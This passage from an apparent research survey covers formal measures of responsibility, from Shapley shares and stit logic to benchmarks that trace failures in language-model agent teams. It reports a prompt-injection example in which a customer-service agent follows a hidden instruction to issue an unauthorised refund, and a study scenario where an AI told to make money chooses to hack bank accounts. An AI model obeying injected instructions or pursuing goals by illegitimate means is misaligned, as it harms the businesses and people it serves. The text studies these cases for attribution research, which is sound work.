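The main example is a committee of seven in which a bill needs four votes to pass. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. In the basic case, one of the five thinks each of the other members had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thinks that *n* members working together could have raised everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points, at a cost of 100*n*, and that changing her own vote would have cost 2,000. The table shows the effect of changing one detail.

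| Case | Blame of the committee | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| basic case | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| changing her vote would have cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| she thinks the others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| she thinks pressure adds only 3*n* points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| she votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

A member who votes yes still has a small share of the blame, because she could have put pressure on the others. When pressure is less effective, the committee's blame falls but her share rises slightly, since her own vote matters more. Each row uses one member's beliefs and costs. If we judge each member by her own beliefs, the shares come from different totals and need not add up to any one group's blame.

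Friedenberg and Halpern note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject efficiency in some cases. In 1968, he compared collective responsibility to a delicious stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The Shapley value assigns a number to each member of a group, but on Cooper's view that number need not correspond to any real share of the responsibility.

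### When the outcome depends on luck

The stit definitions have a further problem when the agents' choices leave the outcome partly to chance. Streit, in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, shows this with two cases:

- Alice carries a vase outside and Bob, who could also have done so, does not. It happens to rain, and the rain ruins the vase.
- Alice and Bob each choose to load a gun with a bullet instead of a blank, and both shoot a victim, who dies. Two bullets are certain to kill, while one might or might not.

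Intuitively, Alice is responsible for the vase, and both shooters are responsible for the death.

| Definition | Alice, for the vase | Each shooter, for the death |
|---|---|---|
| active responsibility | no | no |
| counterfactual responsibility | no | no |
| passive responsibility | yes | no |
| given what the others did, the agent's action made an avoidable outcome certain | no | yes |
| the agent had an option that made the outcome less likely | yes | yes |

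Passive responsibility fails for the shooters because Alice could not have guaranteed the victim's survival by loading a blank, given Bob's bullet. The definition in the fourth row, which Streit introduces, handles the shooters but not the vase, because it might not have rained. Contributive responsibility gives the same answers as Streit's definition.

Streit concludes that all the definitions without probabilities are special cases of the principle in the last row. For example, active responsibility is the case where the agent's choice gave the outcome a probability of 1, and counterfactual responsibility is the case where some alternative would have given it a probability of 0. Like "could have prevented it", the principle has two readings, depending on whether we hold the others' actual actions fixed. Streit thinks neither is always correct. Holding their actions fixed makes more sense,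 for instance, if the agent knew what the others would do.

An agent can make an outcome more likely without causing it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy sometimes misses. Billy's throw makes the bottle more likely to break, even if Suzy's rock then gets there first and breaks it. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, therefore treat causing an outcome and making it more likely as separate grounds for responsibility.

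### The snowy junction

Mu and Najib combine probabilities with Shapley shares. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The crash happens only if neither car stops.

The probability of a crash depends on what both cars do. Mu and Najib therefore assume that agents outside a coalition do whatever makes the outcome least likely. A coalition's value is then the crash probability that its members' actions guarantee, whatever the other agents do.

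| Coalition | What the other cars do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| neither car | both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| the first car | the second brakes | 0.6 |
| the second car | the first brakes | 0.2 |
| both cars | there are no others | 1 |

There are two orders in which the cars can join.

| Order | The first car adds | The second car adds |
|---|---|---|
| first car, then second | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
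| second car, then first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The first car has the larger share because it was more likely to stop if it braked. The shares add up to 0.88 instead of 1 because a risk of 0.12 was unavoidable, and neither car is responsible for it. If both cars brake and slide into each other anyway, both shares are 0.

The assumption about outsiders extends sufficiency to cases involving chance, since a coalition has a value of 1 when its actions make the outcome certain. This assumption suits outcomes that everyone would want to avoid. For desirable outcomes, Mu and Najib suggest assuming instead that outsiders make the outcome as likely as possible.

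They prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents who contribute equally have equal shares, and that an agent who adds nothing to any coalition has a share of 0. They also state that an agent's share cannot fall when we replace an outcome with a broader one, as long as the broader one is avoidable, but this is not always true. If Adam and Ben both push, Adam has a share of 1/2 in the outcome "Adam and Ben push" but none in the broader outcome "Ben pushes".

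### Risk before and after the event

A share of the risk can look too small once the harm has occurred. Suppose the first car brakes but slides into the junction and hits the second car, which did not brake. By Mu and Najib's formula, the second car's share is only 0.08, because not braking raised the risk from 0.12 to 0.2. But given that the first car failed to stop, braking would have given the second car a 0.4 probability of avoiding the collision.

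Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar difference. Joe sprays insecticide on his field, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so before anyone knows whether he will catch one, the spraying costs him an expected $30. If he does catch a cold, the chance that he would have stayed healthy without the spray is one in three. Joe's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

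Someone can also be responsible for the risk itself, even if no harm follows. Dastani's lecture slides, *Causality and Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems* (2025), keep a yes-or-no verdict but apply it to risks above a threshold. A group is responsible if the risk is above the threshold, the group could have kept it at or below the threshold, and no smaller group within it could have. In his example, Alice drives home drunk, with a 0.2 chance of a crash, when she could have taken a taxi, with a 0.01 chance.

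If the threshold is 0.05, Alice is responsible even if she gets home safely. With a stricter threshold of 0.005, she is not responsible, because the taxi would have exceeded it too. A stricter safety standard can therefore excuse a reckless choice if no available option meets it.

### What should a measure of responsibility satisfy?

Hiller and colleagues compare measures of responsibility by listing the properties a good measure should have. Their models include both risks with known probabilities and uncertainties nobody can assign a probability to. They do not assign probabilities to other agents' choices. Hiller and Heitzig (2021) explain in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* that doing so would excuse the members of a firing squad.

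Hiller and colleagues first score each decision from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, a self-driving car meets a deer. Suppose swerving has a 0.3 chance of avoiding a crash. If the car goes straight, it crashes only if the deer stays where it is, and the car has no estimate of how likely that is.

| Measure | What it scores | Swerving | Keeping straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| guaranteed likelihood | the increase in the risk that remains even if all the unknowns turn out well | 0.7 | 0 |
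| risk taking | the most by which the choice could turn out to be worse than the best alternative | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| negligence | the risk-taking score minus the lowest such score available | 0.4 | 0 |

The next table shows which of their axioms each measure satisfies.

| Axiom | Guaranteed likelihood | Risk taking | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a choice has the same score in situations that the agent cannot tell apart | no | yes | yes |
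| a choice that made harm certain scores 1 if every alternative was certain to be safe | yes | yes | no |
| a choice that made safety certain scores 0 if every alternative was certain to be harmful | yes | no | yes |
| if nothing depends on chance or outside events, some individual is responsible for every avoidable harm | yes | yes | no |
| every group has a strategy that is certain to avoid responsibility | yes | no | yes |

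To get a total for several decisions, Hiller and colleagues recommend multiplying together the amounts by which the scores fall short of 1, then subtracting the result from 1. If a machine operator twice ignores a warning and each decision scores 0.9, the total is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Adding the scores could give more than 1, and averaging them would let the operator dilute a bad decision with harmless ones. They prove that theirs is the only way of combining scores that meets four conditions:

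- the total changes linearly with each score;
- the order of the scores does not matter;
- a score of 0 changes nothing;
- a single score of 1 makes the total 1.

No measure satisfies all the axioms in the table. Suppose two cars drive towards each other and will crash unless both move to their own right or both to their own left. The second car cannot see which way the first is going, so moving right must have the same score for the second car in either case. But if the first car is moving right, the second car's moving right makes safety certain and should score 0. If the first is moving left, the same move makes a crash certain and should score 1.

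Hiller and colleagues also prove that if a measure gives an agent the same score in situations the agent cannot tell apart, then either some avoidable harms are no one's responsibility or some agents cannot avoid responsibility. If the two cars crash, the risk-taking measure gives each a score of 1, although neither had a safer option. The negligence measure gives each a score of 0, so nobody is responsible for the crash.

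## Applying the definitions to AI agents: planning and tracing failures

An agent choosing a plan does not know what the other agents will do, so it can work out only what it might be responsible for. Parker and colleagues say that an agent anticipates a kind of responsibility for an outcome if following its plan would make it responsible in that way in at least one case. A case consists of a starting state that the agent considers possible and a plan for each of the other agents.

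If all three men push the heavy car, Carl is not passively responsible for the fall, because the other two were enough. But before he pushes, he has to consider the case in which only Ben pushes with him. The car would then fall, but would have stayed on the road if Carl had waited. Carl therefore anticipates passive responsibility if he plans to push, even though he may never bear it. He does not if he plans to wait, because his waiting never makes the car fall.

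### Coordinating without communication

Suppose the three men want to keep the car on the road but cannot talk to each other. None of them can guarantee this alone, because the other two might push. But if each rejects any plan that could make him passively responsible for the fall, all three wait and the car stays on the road.

Parker and colleagues prove that this works in general. If every agent's plan avoids anticipated passive responsibility for missing a goal, the agents reach the goal, unless no joint plan could have reached it. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

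1. Suppose the agents fail although another joint plan would have succeeded. The failure was avoidable, so by the completeness theorem at least one agent, say Carl, is contributively responsible for it.
2. Carl therefore belongs to a coalition whose actions made failure certain, while the actions of its other members did not. So there is a successful joint plan in which those other members act exactly as they did.
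3. Now let everyone except Carl follow that successful plan while Carl keeps to his own. The whole coalition is acting as it originally did, so the agents fail.
4. In this case, Carl could have turned failure into success by following his part of the successful plan. He is passively responsible, so his plan anticipated passive responsibility, which contradicts the assumption.

The last three steps also show that any plan that could make an agent contributively responsible could make it passively responsible. The converse holds because passive responsibility implies contributive responsibility. The two notions are therefore equivalent for assessing plans before the event, although applying them to the three pushers afterwards gives different results.

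### When a safe plan exists

The theorem helps only if every agent has a plan that avoids anticipated passive responsibility. In every case the agent considers possible, such a plan must fail only if all the agent's other plans would have failed too. Many problems have no such plan, including the one with two self-driving cars that collide if they make the same choice.

In the junction example, whether each vehicle has a safe plan depends on the goal. If the goal is only to avoid a collision, each vehicle has a safe plan, which is never to move. The theorem then holds, but neither vehicle crosses. If the goal is for both vehicles to cross within two steps, neither has a safe plan. Going first fails if the other also goes first, and waiting for one step fails if the other also waits.

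Parker and colleagues prove that every agent has a plan that avoids anticipating agentive active responsibility for failure, which would mean knowingly making failure certain. If success is possible in some case the agent considers, the agent can do its own part in that case, which leaves success possible. If success is impossible in every case, failure is inevitable and nobody is responsible for it. They suggest that developers could use this result to verify that an artificial agent will never be actively responsible for violating a given value. But the guarantee is weak, because the three men can all meet it and still push the car off the cliff.

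If an agent has a plan that it knows will succeed, it must choose such a plan to avoid anticipating passive responsibility for failure. If it chose a plan that might fail, and that plan did fail, it would be passively responsible because the guaranteed plan would have worked.

The next table compares the difficulty of attribution and anticipation. A problem in the class Δ₂ᵖ can be solved by solving at most a polynomial number of NP problems.

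| Kind of responsibility | Attribution | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| passive | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| contributive | in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-complete |
| active | two NP questions | in Δ₂ᵖ |
| agentive active | in Δ₂ᵖ | in Δ₂ᵖ |

The complexity bound for contributive responsibility is lower before the event because contributive responsibility then coincides with passive responsibility, so checking it does not require a search through the coalitions.

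Parker and colleagues also outline how existing planning software could check a plan for anticipated passive responsibility. The modeller makes a second copy of every object and has the software run two versions of events side by side, with the other agents required to act identically in both. In the first, the agent follows its intended plan and fails, and in the second it does something else and succeeds. If the software finds such a pair, the plan is unsafe.

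Finding a safe plan looks harder than checking one. There must exist a plan that does at least as well as every alternative in every case, and this "there exists, for all" pattern puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ. Parker and colleagues leave finding plans to future work.

### Strategies and several values

De Giacomo and colleagues extend anticipated responsibility from fixed plans to strategies for a single agent facing an environment. They prove that each kind corresponds to a property that researchers in automated planning already study.

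| The agent anticipates | Exactly when |
|---|---|
| active responsibility for success | its strategy guarantees success, and success was not inevitable |
| passive responsibility for failure | some other strategy would succeed in a situation where its own fails |
| inexcusable passive responsibility for failure | some other strategy never does worse than its own and sometimes does better |

A strategy that avoids passive responsibility is called dominant, but it can still fail. If a plant has to stay completely dry, never watering it is dominant, even though rain could wet the plant.

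Best-effort strategies always exist and avoid inexcusable passive responsibility. They are also dominant if any strategy is dominant, and they guarantee success if any strategy does. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore consider inexcusable passive responsibility the most useful notion for choosing a strategy. However, the coordination theorem still fails for this notion. When the two cars choose simultaneously, both options are best-effort for each car, so they can crash without either being inexcusably responsible.

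The refined notion is also harder to check. Checking whether a strategy is dominant is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula for the outcome, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with that length. Checking whether a strategy is best-effort is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can be doubly exponential.

Real agents usually have more than one goal. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) give the example of Anna, a robot with several cleaning tasks in a shopping centre. Suppose Anna does nothing when she could have watered the plants or emptied the bins, but not both. She is responsible for the dry plants and for the full bins separately, but not for the two together, because no choice of hers would have avoided both. A statement of her responsibility must also mention anything her choice achieved that the alternative would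 have prevented.

To choose a strategy, Anna finds the worst set of results that each strategy could make her passively responsible for, then picks the one whose worst set is least bad. The 2024 paper proves that this is the same as minimising regret, an established rule in decision theory that compares each result with the best one available given what the others did. There is always a strategy that minimises regret, so Anna can use the rule even when no strategy is safe. But the rule does not help the two cars coordinate, because their options have equally bad worst cases.

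Anna has an excuse for not choosing an alternative if her strategy would have done better than the alternative had Ben acted differently. The excuse should not also depend on whether her strategy could have won by at least as much as it lost. The next table, which gives the number of tasks completed, shows why.

| Anna's strategy | Ben's first option | Ben's second option | Ben's third option |
|---|---|---|---|
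| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose Anna follows B and Ben takes his first option. She completes no tasks, whereas she would have completed three by following A. B never beats A by more than two tasks, so she has no excuse and should have preferred A. By the same reasoning, she should prefer B to C and C to A, so her preferences form a cycle.

### Tracing a failure in a team of language models

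Language-model agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as searching the web or running code. When a team of agents fails, the developer has a log of every step and wants to know which step to fix. The 2025 Who&When benchmark tests whether a program can identify the responsible agent and step from the log of a failed run.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the root cause as the earliest decisive error. This is close to passive responsibility, with an added rule for choosing among several candidates.

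*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that early attempts identified the correct step only 25.5% of the time on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other. By February 2026, Wang and colleagues' system, which first converts the log into a graph of which agents used which others' results, had reached 52.0% on systems generated by an algorithm and 29.3% on systems built by hand. It identified the right agent about 77% of the time on both.

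These figures measure agreement with human readers. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) follows Who&When's labelling method, asking annotators to apply the counterfactual definition without running the counterfactual. *Who&When Pro*, the successor to Who&When, creates failures by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases in which the result changes from success to failure. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 source benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error.

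Every labeled error in the new benchmark passes the but-for test because the run succeeded without it. The benchmark therefore excludes runs that already contained another error sufficient for failure, so it does not test how well a program handles that kind of overdetermination.

Injected errors can also leave patterns that reveal where they are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines a different benchmark, ALFAgent, in which no reasoning follows the faulty step, so picking the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but adding task-related reasoning after the faulty step lowered their scores by up to 99 points.

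### Replacing one step and running the rest

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test for causes by intervention. Their system takes the failed run of a single agent and does the following for each step:

1. A language model that sees the step, its context and information about the failure proposes three small corrections.
2. The system replaces the step with each correction and works through the later steps again.
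3. The step scores 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

Bonagiri and colleagues call the result a Causal Responsibility Score. It is essentially a but-for test of whether the failure would have occurred without the step. It more precisely resembles passive responsibility, because one successful alternative is enough to attribute the failure to the step.

This test differs from the definition for plans in two ways. First, a score of 0 shows only that three particular corrections failed, so another might have worked. Second, because the later steps run again, the test holds fixed how the agent tends to respond, not what it actually did later. An earlier step therefore scores 0 if a later step would have introduced the same error anyway, as with a killer who has a backup ready.

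CausalFlow found successful corrections for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate was highest for school mathematics, at 52.4%, and lowest for difficult web searches, at 21.9%, where the agent had often failed to find the necessary information. The system reran the later steps only on the programming benchmark. On the other three, a model predicted what would have happened.

Two more language models then review each proposed cause, and the system averages their verdicts with the score. The result therefore depends partly on the reviewers' judgement, although the method was meant to be a test. If both reviewers reject a step, it can lose its status as a confirmed cause even though correcting it led to success.

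### Random behaviour and interacting steps

A language model may act differently when given the same situation twice, so a single rerun may succeed by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore compares probabilities. It keeps everything before a chosen step fixed, has the same model make the decision again many times, and measures how often the run still fails.

In his example, a customer-service agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

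Remaking an early decision means remaking all the later ones too, so looking up the order may seem to matter simply because the agent gets another chance to refuse the refund. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment.

This rule identifies the last chance to avoid failure, whereas Who&When identifies the first error. If one agent miscalculates a figure and a second, which sometimes catches such mistakes, misses this one, the failure is attributed to the first agent under Who&When's definition and to the second under Shah's rule. Like achievement stit, which depends only on the move that removed the last possibility of avoiding an outcome, the point of commitment can leave out the agents whose earlier actions made that last chance necessary.

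Some failures need two mistakes. If Shah's method holds one mistake fixed, the other seems fully responsible, so the two effects add up to about 2. Shah therefore also computes each step's Shapley share. The value of a set of steps is the chance of a bad result when those steps stay as they were and the model regenerates all the others.

In one test, a run ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The shares are expected to total 0.91, so each step must go wrong with probability 0.3, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Each step's exact share is then the average of 0.3 − 0.09 and 1 − 0.3, or 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. But he has checked his methods only on artificial models whose causes he knew, and the methods do not cover real tools with lasting effects.

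Remaking a decision with the same model also changes what "could have done otherwise" means. If the customer-service agent always obeys hidden instructions, remaking its decisions never prevents the failure, so no step shows any effect, even though the agent had the option of refusing the refund. The definitions of passive and counterfactual responsibility count any available action, however unlikely the agent was to take it. CausalFlow is closer to these definitions in this respect, because its corrections can be actions the agent would never have chosen.

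### Must someone run the counterfactual?

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compare the judgements of models that read logs with the results of reruns. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 of its failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations per run, and estimated its chance of success at each point. A step's share of responsibility is the drop in that chance over the step, divided by the chance at the start of the run. In a failed run the shares add up to 1, and a step that partly repairs earlier damage has a negative share.

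Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read the same runs and tried to identify the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers picked the step with the largest drop in the chance of success, and 66% of the steps they named showed no drop. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did only somewhat better. Ten of the steps the annotator chose were tested, and 5 of them showed no drop.

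Some of these answers may still be right. An agent that would almost always make a certain mistake already has a low chance of success before making it, so the mistake causes little or no drop in that chance. But three judges from different model families also rarely agreed, naming the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, 10 of which had succeeded.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) concludes that reading a finished log cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. In one set of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. This does not show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the labelled test tasks used them.

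They propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should either restore the situation at that point, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue, or use a method validated against such tests. They cite a study of coding agents that used such a comparison to separate an agent's own mistakes from those it inherited. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in a clean copy of the software but 36.5% in a copy that carried over the results of earlier work.

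A saved state can fail to restore the situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The final results were the same throughout and no language model was used, so it remains unclear how much such errors would distort a real attribution.

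The argument for running the counterfactual is convincing for failures inside a test environment. Running it is less practical once an agent has sent an email or moved money, because nobody can return the recipient or the bank to an earlier state. An investigator then needs a simulation, and the result depends on how well the simulation predicts other people's behaviour.

### Conditions that the tracing systems leave out

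None of these systems tests what the agent knew. CausalFlow's corrections come from a model that is given information about how the run failed, so a step can score 1 even if nothing available to the agent at the time indicated that another choice was better. The innocent Luther, who unknowingly cut the wrong wire, would also score 1.

Remaking the decision, as Shah does, comes closer to accounting for what the agent did not know, because the model receives only the information the agent had seen. This resembles the requirement that a strategy be uniform. But remaking the decision still does not show that the agent had reason to expect the failure or knew which choice would prevent it.

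Wang and colleagues partly allow for ignorance by tracing bad data to its source. If an agent calculates correctly with a false figure it received, their system assigns responsibility to whoever introduced the figure. A planner is responsible if it keeps repeating the same command despite errors, but if it tries new approaches and the agent carrying out its instructions keeps failing, that agent is responsible. Because these rules track where an error began, they would also clear an agent that passed on a figure it knew was false.

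A knowledge condition may be easier to apply to language-model agents than to people, because the log often contains everything an agent had read before it acted. An investigator could ask for corrections based only on that material, but could not tell from the log alone what the model would have inferred from it.

Most of the systems also look for a single agent and step, so they cannot attribute a failure to a coalition. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* notes that other researchers consider a single label often ill-posed. These systems don't represent duties either. If nobody checked a calculation, the log contains no faulty check to replace, and it may not show whose job it was to check.

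### How people divide responsibility between a human and an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US to rate causes on a scale from 0 to 100. All five experiments used versions of one story, in which someone loses money because a human or an AI hacks bank accounts. In the first experiment's version, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI chooses to do it by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42.

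The second experiment recruited 159 people and varied how much the AI decided for itself. The third recruited 160 and swapped the roles of the human and the AI. The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings, divided by how much that difference varied between participants.

| What happens | Causal rating of the human | Causal rating of the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| the human tells the AI to hack, and it does | 82 | 62 | 0.52 |
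| the human tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 0.69 |
| the AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 0.58 |
| the AI tells the human to hack, and the human does | 84 | 56 | 0.67 |
| the AI tells the human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 93 | 27 | about 1.8 |

If the theft in the first row needs both the order and its execution, the case has the same form as Adam and Ben pushing the heavy car. Both agents are passively and contributively responsible, neither is actively responsible, and their Shapley shares are equal. Participants agreed that both were needed, since they thought the loss about equally unlikely if either agent were absent. They still gave the human a causal rating 20 points higher, so their ratings reflected more than a but-for test.

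Knowledge helps explain the second row. Participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the loss at 69 and the user's at 42. These ratings fit an agentive definition that requires the outcome to be reasonably likely from the agent's point of view. They also fit Canavotto's condition, because theft is not an expected result of asking for money.

The ratings for the swapped roles are harder to explain with the formal definitions. Participants rated a human who orders the hacking at 82, but an AI that gives the same order at 56. None of the definitions considers whether an agent is human, so they treat the two cases alike if the options and knowledge are the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous. Participants may have imagined an AI that could not refuse, and under the formal definitions an agent with only one option is never passively responsible.

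The last two experiments, with 160 recruits each, added parties to the story. One introduced the AI's developer, who had either ignored a failed safety test or never run a safety test. Participants rated the developer about as causal as a user who ordered the theft. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI.

The other experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the split reduced the user's causal rating from 51 to 25. Passive responsibility and Chockler and Halpern's degree would not change, because the user's request was as necessary as before. A Shapley share would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 if all three parties were needed. It would fall by the same amount for a user who ordered the theft, but that user's causal rating barely changed.
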